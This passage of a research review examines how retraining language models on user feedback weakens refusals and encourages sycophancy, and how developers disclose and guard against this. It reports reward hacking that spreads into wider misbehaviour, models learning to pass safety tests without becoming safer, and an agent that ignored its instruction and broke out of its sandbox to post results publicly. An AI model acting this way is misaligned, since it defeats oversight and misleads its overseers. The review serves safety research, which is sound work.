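Harmless experience in a prompt doesn't always have this effect. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that seven models became safer after completing ordinary tasks in the same conversation. The paper traces most of the improvement to the user's earlier requests rather than the agent's responses. The notes that Zhao and colleagues studied mainly preserve the agent's side, as reusable procedures, which may be why they had the opposite effect.

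Zhao and colleagues also added notes from 50 harmful tasks. Notes on tasks the agent had carried out made it still less safe. Notes on refusals largely prevented the increase in unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

### OpenClaw-RL and training on every reply

Researchers have also built systems that put this kind of experience into the weights. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that works with its user's files and online accounts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, update the model behind it while people use it. After each answer, a judge model reads the user's reply and votes +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint. For each likely token in the answer, the system then calculates

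Δ = log p( token | conversation and hint ) − log p( token | conversation )

Training moves each token's probability in the direction the hint would have moved it. A cap limits how much any one hint can affect a token. The system updates the model after every 16 samples.

In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, all using the same small model. The small model learned their preferences after about ten sessions on average. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and complained about features such as bold text and numbered lists. The training handled this preference like any other, because its signal was whether the user was satisfied.

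The system counts a repeated request as a sign of dissatisfaction, which could be a problem for refusals. In Kireyev's log of risky conversations, people often repeated requests that the model had refused, and each repeat could count against the refusal. A complaint such as "you should have just answered" could become a hint to comply. When several people share a model, one user's complaints could also change the answers that others get.

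Nobody seems to have tested whether continuous updates from live use erode safety training. The main experiments measure how quickly the model adapts and how well it performs tasks, not whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tests OpenClaw's safety by corrupting the agent's stored skills, identity and knowledge rather than its weights.

Newer methods extract even more training data from each comment. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent retries a finished task in copies of the user's workspace. The agent scores these extra attempts itself, guided by the user's one piece of feedback. The method improved two small models while preserving their general abilities. But one mistaken or malicious comment could influence several training examples.

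### Whether a learned hack spreads

Reward hacks are more worrying if learning one makes a model misbehave elsewhere, and a 2025 Anthropic study found that it can. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's production training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The study did not involve user feedback, so it does not show that hacks learned from users have the same effect.

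Outsiders can't examine Claude's weights or repeat its training, so Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program exit early and report success. For some models, they described the loopholes in the prompt and included an instruction not to use them. They fine-tuned others on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes.

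All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, and two of them also did so after training on the documents. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but a version from a second run of the same training did so in 39%. The same two versions gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% and 7.5% of general questions about their goals and values. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misbehaviour when it learned to cheat from the prompt.

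Some of the misbehaviour may have come from the training documents rather than from cheating, since in two models training on the documents increased it before any reinforcement learning. The researchers also had to teach the models about the loopholes, whereas Composer found its hacks through ordinary use.

The closest evidence from simulated user feedback is also mixed. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour spread between some settings, but not from booking tasks to therapy conversations. Side effects can also be harmless. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. Cursor fixed both of Composer's known hacks but reports no test of whether the hacks had affected the model's behaviour elsewhere.

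### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test applies to the weights the developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. The model learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, so it refuses less often. After thousands of conversations, the original test no longer describes its behaviour. Some of the refusals lost in this thought experiment would have been needless.

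Cursor's system is easier to test than this imaginary assistant, because each checkpoint goes through automated tests before release and then stays fixed until the next one. The company could include harmful requests in the tests for every cycle. But human experts can't complete a long investigation within a five-hour cycle, so they would be reporting on a version that users no longer have.

Testing becomes harder still if each customer's model learns separately. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and each version would need its own tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every change when changes are frequent and specific to each user. They propose running copies through many simulated histories before release to learn which kinds of experience lead to harmful behaviour. Developers would then use the results to forecast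 how each deployed system will develop. They acknowledge that accurate forecasts may be impossible, as they are for some physical systems in which small differences grow over time. Early results can also mislead. The Qwen model, for example, began to target users only in the second half of its training.

Safeguards outside the model can become outdated too. Developers tune monitoring systems on the released version, so the systems may miss new kinds of failure or flag requests that the model has since learned to handle well. Repeated testing becomes less reliable if test conversations enter the training data, because the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

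The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which might be faster than testing thousands of prompts. The choice of mechanism would matter a great deal. In Cao and colleagues' study, a monitor that checked only whether models could still recognize harmful requests would have passed even those that had lost most of their refusals.

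Tests can miss problems even when a model's weights don't change. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Continuous updating adds to this problem because a failure that the first test missed can get worse as the weights change.

### Which systems learn this way today

In early 2026, the leading general-purpose models were not updated continuously from live use. The Oxford group wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached them, and Transformer and Lawfare gave similar accounts. One reason is that neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Transformer also warned that enough live updates, even from well-meaning users, would probably make a model forget its initial training.

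No developer of a leading chatbot appears to have announced such a system since then, though outsiders can't be certain because companies disclose little about how often they change a deployed model. The clearest commercial exception is Composer, a specialized coding model. Developers of general chatbots usually collect feedback on one version and use it to train a later one. This gave Meta roughly a month to test each version of its character chatbots. Much of the published research still uses small models, as Kongsilp did in November 2026.

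## Technical measures that protect refusals during retraining

A developer can protect refusals by selecting the training data, adjusting the objective, limiting how the weights may change, repairing the model afterwards, or adding a safeguard outside the model. Researchers have tested most of these measures on public fine-tuning datasets or on models that train on problems they generate themselves, and only a few on user feedback.

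### Screening the training data

The simplest screen is a classifier that discards harmful conversations. This catches the most damaging examples, but according to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, such classifiers cover only predefined categories of harm. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Cleaning heart-reaction data with a safety classifier barely helped Meta.

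Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compared screening training examples by their content with screening them by how they would change the model. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. The researchers computed gradients for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection that includes WildChat conversations, and for a separate set of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of Tulu examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers. For the content screen, they removed the 20% that a language model graded least safe. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded after fine-tuning.

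| Model | All data | Content screen | Gradient screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The content screen made almost no difference. The gradient screen cut successful attacks by 15 to 22% in relative terms, and scores for needless refusals, knowledge, code and maths usually stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Many attacks still succeeded. However, an algorithm had optimized these prompts to break the models, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle ordinary harmful requests. The removed examples included many simple coding tasks and word problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they have not shown that this causes the damage.

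Other screens use a model's activations. The best known uses persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers compare a model's activations when its answers show a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when they don't. The average difference gives a direction for that trait, and training examples that score high along this direction are likely to strengthen it.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri extended this idea to lost refusals. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. During DPO, it had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For 150 such requests, they subtracted the activations for the earlier checkpoint's refusal from those for the later checkpoint's compliant answer, and averaged the results into a vector v. They then scored each DPO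 training pair by

cosine similarity( v, a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer) )

where a is the average activation of the earlier checkpoint as it reads an answer. A high score suggests that the pair pushes the model towards the same unwanted compliance.

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and repeating DPO cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 prompts from LMSYS. This did not worsen maths or instruction-following, or increase needless refusals. Keeping those pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected answers cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly lowered maths scores. Once built, the screen that scored the pairs cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for a language-model judge.

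Language models had written the training answers, so the test did not use user feedback. But in the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. A user's complaint about a valid refusal could produce the same kind of pair. A drawback is that the developer has to train once, notice the lost refusals and train again.

*DataShield* (2026) avoids that by building its direction from pairs of compliant answers and refusals before any retraining. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 harmless examples with the smallest shift towards compliance were safer than before fine-tuning. A different 2026 paper, also called *DataShield*, can keep an example but exclude its risky passages from training, though this makes the model slightly less useful. Such screens could make it harder to correct needless refusals, because a good answer to a request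 the model used to refuse is also a large shift towards compliance.

### Adding refusal examples

Developers can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to the retraining data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes earlier work in which a model often answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely when refusals made up only about 5% of its fine-tuning examples.

Other models have needed far more refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and a varying amount of general data. The best balance came with a mix of 40% general data and about 50% refusals. The model then scored 93.8% on safety and wrongly refused 8.8% of harmless requests. In an earlier version, adding refusals without more general data had cut the general share from about 49% to 10.6%, and needless refusals nearly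 doubled.

Training on harmless requests that look harmful can help limit needless refusals. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 15 combinations of these requests and harmful ones, and found the best balance with 1,200 of each. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models also had fewer needless refusals when trained on the reasons for declining, without an explicit statement of refusal. This held at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

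Adding more safety data does not always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models on maths problems and found that a small number of examples from one safety dataset sharply reduced successful attacks. Larger amounts sometimes increased them again, possibly because the examples covered too narrow a range of risks.

These experiments all used ordinary fine-tuning data. When models were trained on user feedback instead, explicit safety examples made BlenderBot much safer but did little to stop the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where the examples covered different situations from those in which the manipulation occurred.

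### Setting a limit on harm

In the earlier invented example of a weighted sum of rewards, a small weight on user approval was enough to make compliance score higher than refusal. Constrained optimization replaces the fixed safety weight with a limit on harm. In Safe RLHF, a well-known version, one model scores helpfulness and another scores harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective, which in the notation used earlier is

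maximize  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )  subject to  E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is the harm score, known as the cost, and d is the limit the developer sets. Training therefore maximizes reward while keeping expected harm below the limit. To enforce this, it subtracts λ( E[c] − d ) from the objective and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. A simple version of the adjustment is

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( average cost − d ) )

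where η sets the size of each step. When harm exceeds the limit, λ rises and the cost counts for more in the next update, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, and the model can pursue reward more freely.

In the invented example, compliance gained 0.26 from helpfulness and approval but scored 0.8 lower on safety, so a safety weight of 0.3 was slightly too low to favour refusal. A multiplier that started at 0.3 would keep rising while harm exceeded the limit. Once the multiplier passed 0.325, refusal would score higher again.

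A limit on average harm can still allow rare harm. If 4% of requests are harmful and each harmful answer gets a harm score of 1, a model that complies with all of them has an average score of only 0.04. That average would satisfy a limit of 0.05, so λ would never rise. A developer would need to measure the average score on harmful requests alone.

Several variants change how training enforces the safety limit. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model stays within the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average harm score exceeds the limit. This is simpler, but the developer has to choose a large enough penalty.

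User approval could serve as the reward in such a system, with the limit still in force. But Safe RLHF learns its helpfulness and harmfulness scores from separate sets of preference labels, and a thumbs-up doesn't separate the two. Some of the evidence also comes from very small models, such as the 70-million-parameter one used in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. A tight limit can also make a model less useful, especially if the cost model scores harmless answers as harmful.

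### Limiting changes inside the model

An ordinary KL penalty doesn't specifically protect refusals. Qi and colleagues prevented most of the loss of refusals in Llama-2, with little harm to task performance, by concentrating a penalty on the first five tokens of each response. Restricting which weights can change, as LoRA does, helps less, since every LoRA model in Cao and colleagues' main comparison still refused less often after training on Alpaca.

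Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, protect the parts of the model that produce refusals. They use a transcoder, which breaks the model's internal computation into many separate features. With 1,429 harmful prompts, they identify the features that most raise the probability of a refusal. These made up 1.2 to 1.8% of the total. Switching them off in a small Llama model reduced its refusal rate on 520 other harmful prompts from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no systematic effect.

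During retraining, a penalty discourages these features from moving away from their original activations, while the rest can change freely:

maximize  task objective − λ · Σ KL( original activation ‖ current activation )

The sum covers only the refusal features, and λ is now a fixed weight. In tests on models that improve their reasoning by training on their own output, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% in 500 steps without protection, but stayed above 95% with anchoring. The table gives results for a larger model and for a much longer run.

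| Run | Safety, unprotected | Safety, anchored | Capability, unprotected | Capability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

In a comparison test, adding a safety reward based on Safe RLHF's cost model prevented only part of the decline and reduced the gains in capability.

Anchoring barely affected capability, but needless refusals may be a problem. The reported rate was below 18% on 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests, and a rate near that would be high for such ordinary questions. Anchoring could also preserve needless refusals that a developer wants to correct, since the same features may produce both needless and warranted refusals.

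The results need replication. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and it reports the same safety score without protection, 69.85%, for two different models. The large loss of safety without protection contrasts with Cho and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on maths and code left safety intact. Liu, Fu and Ho did not test their method with a reward for user approval, which could directly discourage refusals.

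### Restoring safety after retraining

A developer can also repeat safety training as the last step. This can restore refusals regardless of why they were lost, but it may also bring back needless refusals that had been corrected. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on refusals of harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers to a broader set of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the share of harmless prompts it refused on one test rose from 2% to 74%.

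Harmless look-alikes also reduce needless refusals when they are used in the final stage of training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes mixing harmful prompts one-to-one with harmless ones worded like jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of such harmless prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the success rate of real jailbreaks rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. That refusal rate is still high, so a developer who ends each update with safety training has to test for needless refusals every time.

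Another option is to train safety separately and merge it in. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained an "agentic teacher" for coding, science and tool use, and an "alignment teacher" for safety, accuracy and conversation. A third model, the student, then wrote its own answers, and training reduced this quantity at each token:

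KL( student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities )

The student learned from the alignment teacher on all safety prompts and from the agentic teacher on coding tasks. It broadly matched both teachers' abilities, with some gaps.

Safety data made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's supervised fine-tuning examples and 5% of its reinforcement learning tasks. These safety tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one. Reinforcement learning made the teacher more cautious, and merging partly reversed that change. The table gives the relative change in each rate.

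| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Merging | −4.4% | +9.9% |

Together, the two stages raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. Merging therefore reversed more than half of the safety gain but restored most of the lost compliance. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

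Reflection AI also tested whether the student behaved differently depending on which teacher's training data a prompt resembled. The student still reasoned well on conversational prompts, but it sometimes needed strong cues before it showed behaviour associated with the alignment teacher. It might therefore fail to refuse a harmful request inside what looks like a routine coding task.

The company's human ratings came from annotators rather than live users. A developer could in principle train one teacher on user approval and send harmful prompts to a separate safety teacher. This would protect refusals only on prompts the developer had recognized as harmful, because any other harmful prompts would go to the approval teacher.

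### Classifiers outside the model

Retraining the chat model doesn't change the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, so they still provide protection when refusals weaken. Suppose retraining raises the share of harmful requests that the model complies with from 1% to 20%, and an output classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers. The classifier still blocks most of them, but the share of harmful requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user rises twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

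Classifiers can also interrupt the feedback loop, because users can't praise a harmful answer they never see. But users may give a thumbs-down when a classifier blocks them, and if the developer treats that as a rating of the model's own refusal, the classifier could contribute to the erosion of safety training. Classifiers also take computing power and sometimes block harmless messages. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Beam can leave them out.

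### Learning safety from reports of harm

Feedback can also strengthen safety if users report harmful answers and the developer trains on those reports. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from a simple danger signal. In five small grid worlds, a language model planned a series of moves, then saw a score that did not always reflect safety and a warning, without explanation, for each dangerous step. After every three attempts, it wrote rules for itself to follow in the next round. The rules stayed readable, and the model's weights never changed.

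By the third round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of the five worlds. When the agent reflected on the visible score alone, it sometimes became less safe. In a boat race where its usual strategy was already safe, the agent's median score on a hidden measure of good behaviour fell from 20 to −10 as it tried to exploit the reward. In another world, the agent learned safe behaviour from the visible score alone because the dangerous move also lowered that score.

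The method worked fairly well despite false alarms. When half of safe steps triggered a false warning, performance on the hidden measure fell by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst case. But Gallego did not test missed warnings, which would be the bigger problem with real users, since those who get the harmful help they asked for have no reason to report it.

Reports are therefore better suited to harms that users notice, such as reckless advice or an agent deleting the wrong files. They would also need to be separate from ordinary thumbs-down ratings, because otherwise a complaint about a valid refusal would look the same as a report of a dangerous answer.

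### Manipulation that a harm filter misses

Refusal examples, circuit anchoring and safety training on harmful prompts mainly help preserve refusals. They do little to prevent flattery or manipulation, because a flattering answer to a sincere question doesn't involve a refusal. A limit on harm or an outside classifier could also cover manipulation, but only if the model that scores harm can detect manipulation. The judge in Williams and colleagues' booking simulations often failed to detect it.

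Activation screening is easier to adapt because researchers can build a direction for sycophancy as well as for compliance. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a sycophancy direction to score the data from every stage of a model's training, though a high score only suggests that the data increase sycophancy. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses eight such directions, including sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness, to compare datasets that taught a model false facts. It notes that this kind of screen measures only the traits researchers choose in advance, so it can miss unexpected failures.

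Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tries to predict what DPO will teach a model from the concepts the model represents as it reads the training pairs. Its predictions closely matched what models learned from Dolci, about 260,000 pairs used for Olmo (R² = 0.9). Ai2 notes that the method also found behaviour few people would think to test for, such as a new willingness to write crude fan fiction about flatulence killing fish.

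Such problems were easier to find than to fix. Targeted changes to the data or training restored the refusals that DPO had weakened, but they only partly reduced invented web links and did not fully remove a tendency to praise users' nonsensical ideas about physics. General sycophancy tests had shown almost no change.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found a similar divide. They fine-tuned an OLMo-3 model after filtering its data with language-model judges, probes, activations or gradients. For most behaviours, none of these methods did better than removing examples at random, but refusal was an exception. After 10% of the data was removed, the model told users that their feelings were valid no less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the relevant words. Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the assistant-like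 behaviours they studied, which suggests that some of these behaviours came from earlier training. If so, filtering the newest conversations could not remove them.

Having people other than the user judge the answers may do more to reduce flattery. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from its latest checkpoints, because a model can learn to exploit an older reward model. The annotators rated tone, including whether an answer was sycophantic, and they had less reason than the original user to enjoy the flattery. But an annotator who reads only the conversation still can't tell whether a booking the model confirmed was ever made.

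## What developers say they do when they retrain on user traffic

Developers publish a good deal about whose chats they may train on, but much less about what that training rewards or which of the known safeguards they apply to it. A user's permission to train on a chat is not evidence that a particular model learned from it.

### Which chats companies may use

OpenAI's default depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT unless they opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI trains on data from its business products and its API, which other companies use to build on its models, only if the customer's organization opts in. It tells API customers who opt in that their data will help it measure model quality and inform future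 evaluation and training, so some of the data may be used in tests.

Anthropic's current policy, announced in August 2025, lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The policy doesn't apply to the API or to the versions of Claude for workplaces, governments and education. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user turns the setting off.

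Ratings are an exception to these choices. OpenAI says it can use an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic's *Model training notice* likewise lists chats submitted as feedback separately from chats that users have agreed to share.

This exception increases the share of rated conversations in the data a company can use. Suppose users rate 1% of conversations, and 90% of conversations come from people who have opted out. Out of 100,000 conversations, the company can use all 10,000 from users who haven't opted out, plus the 900 rated ones from users who have. About 9% of the usable conversations (1,000 of 10,900) are then rated. Since raters aren't typical users, widespread opting out could make the data less representative.

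Anthropic's notice also lists conversations flagged for violating its usage policy. These could help or harm refusals, depending on how the company uses them. If it pairs them with refusals, they would be the kind of safety example that helped BlenderBot. It could also use them to train the separate classifiers that detect harmful content. Anthropic gives this as a reason for users to share their chats, saying the data will make its detection systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

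OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data. In their disclosures to the European Union, both companies also describe removing illegal content. Neither company's policy describes a check for complaints about valid refusals, like the one that made a large difference to the reward models of Peng and colleagues.

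A company can also collect or store a signal without training on it. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that leaked source code for Anthropic's coding assistant appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration. That would be implicit feedback, but the code's existence doesn't prove that Anthropic trains on it. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic keeps traffic from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days but says it will not train on that data.

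### What the EU's training-data summaries add

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must disclose whether they trained the model on data from user interactions with their products, including their AI models. The summaries are therefore better evidence about a particular model than a privacy policy, which only sets out what the company may do.

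The table gives the answers for one recent model from each of five developers. The answers for Meta and xAI come from Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, which compares 11 summaries. Google's come from the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a short technical description that Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes.

| Developer and model | Trained on user data? | Stated conditions |
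|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Individuals can opt out |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | The user gave feedback or allowed training |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Google's terms and users' settings |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Yes | – |

A plain "yes" can hide differences in how companies interpreted the question. The form asks separately about interactions with the model itself and with the developer's other products. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers no to the first and yes to the second, probably because the public had not used GPT-6 Astra before its release but had used ChatGPT and Codex with earlier models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) answers yes to both for Claude Opus 5, which was also new, and adds that the company may use data from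 employees' work with internal versions. Someone who compared only the first answers might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on users' chats.

OpenAI's summary also applies to later releases of the same model. If one of those releases is trained on users' conversations with the original GPT-6 Astra, the summary's "no" will be out of date unless OpenAI updates it.

The written explanations are also vaguer than the yes-or-no answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered yes, but OpenAI writes only that it "may use interactions to train our models", and Anthropic that chats "may be used in model training". A yes could mean training on a few thousand conversations or on billions. Anthropic names thumbs and feedback buttons as one source of training data, and it also lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". But it doesn't say whether any of those preferences came from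 users or whether a thumbs-up raised an answer's reward. The rated chats could instead have served as fine-tuning examples or as prompts for new answers.

Outside reviewers have generally found the summaries lacking. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), AIAL objects that Anthropic doesn't list the services from which it collected user data. According to Maynard, Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro answers only three of the six questions about data sources, and an unanswered question shouldn't be taken as a no. The developers supplied all of the answers themselves, and nobody has audited them.

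Some summaries are also hard to find or missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers found several only by accident. By the time of its *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab had found 80 summaries. Its preliminary count listed another 46 models that seemed to need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers are complying. Better compliance would still reveal little about erosion, since the form has no questions about whether a developer used ratings as a reward or tested the effect on refusals.

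### Anthropic's denial and its own disclosure

Anthropic's "yes" for Claude Opus 5 seems to conflict with a statement it made two months later. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes and had shared unpublished information with Claude. He was concerned that Anthropic had used that information to train later models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts".

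Anthropic's September statement contradicts the EU summary if "Claude" means every Claude model and "user transcripts" means any user's chat. The statement doesn't name a model or define "user transcripts", so Anthropic may have meant only the model that searched for the enzymes, or it may not count chats that users rated or agreed to share. The 2025 consumer terms don't resolve this, because they permit training but don't show that it happened. The EU summary is better evidence for Claude Opus 5 because it is a legally required answer about a named model, whereas the September statement responded to a dispute about one discovery.

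### OpenAI and the limits of tracing user data

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in the same month, after one of its systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on a related problem and had used OpenAI's products. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company said that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before its release. But it conceded a small chance that its models had learned from the pair's use of its products through de-identified data (data with identifying details removed).

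OpenAI later made a firmer statement. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, including through training. This statement covers only one person's use of one product during those two months.

Notebookcheck reports that another mathematician, Thom, asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered its training data and whether its system could access them while working on a proof. OpenAI sent a one-line denial, which Thom argues addressed only direct access.

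During the controversy, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a post quoted on Hacker News that the company uses both user feedback and de-identified data to improve its products "in a holistic way", and that every company with a language model does the same. This is good evidence that OpenAI still used feedback in late 2026. But "holistic" could describe many uses, from choosing what to work on next to training a reward model, so the post doesn't establish that thumbs ratings were still a reward signal, as they had been in the GPT-4o update.

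If OpenAI can't connect de-identified data to the people who provided it, it may also struggle to tell which users' data led a model to stop refusing requests it used to refuse, including users who rated responses in bad faith.

Outsiders can crudely test whether developers train on their chats by planting unusual strings in them and checking whether the models reproduce those strings. One Hacker News commenter reported doing this with hundreds of strings across the major chatbots and finding that the models rarely reproduced them. This is weak evidence that the companies don't train on chats, because a model may not memorize a string it has seen once and developers may filter such strings out. The test also can't detect training on ratings, which can make a model more agreeable without teaching it to reproduce text from chats.

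### What OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update

The best account of how a developer decides whether to release a feedback-trained model is still the one OpenAI published in May 2025, after it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. At the time, its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and did not directly block launches. OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users went well.
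- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process.
- In some cases, it would let users volunteer to try a model in an early "alpha" phase and give direct feedback.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts and improve its automated tests and user trials.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block launches could matter most for models trained on user approval, because it lets the company stop a model that users like. It also lets the company act on expert judgment when there is no precise measurement, which it failed to do with GPT-4o.

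OpenAI has published sycophancy results for at least one later model, GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card, a report on safety testing from August 2025, gives lower sycophancy scores for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o and describes using such scores as a reward during training. OpenAI has therefore developed a test for sycophancy, but a published score doesn't show what result would have stopped the launch. Using the scores in training also makes a separate test more important, because the model may learn to score well without becoming less flattering in other situations.

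OpenAI said only that it would offer alpha testing "in some cases", so this promise is harder to assess. Volunteers might also like flattery as much as the users in the earlier trial did. Their feedback would be more helpful if OpenAI asked them to describe specific problems instead of mainly counting how many preferred the new version.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 even though its own assessment found the model "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The model more often complies when a system prompt tells it to assert something it knows to be false. The disclosure lets customers take the problem into account, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has a limit beyond which such a decline would block a launch. It also doesn't identify the cause of the decline, so it isn't evidence about training on user feedback.

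### Tests built from real incidents

Companies can also learn from deployment by turning failures into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of staff and monitored it. The model behaved in ways the existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access.

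In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a coding task only to Slack, but the model instead followed the public project's instructions for contributors, which were to submit results to GitHub. Its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the results publicly.

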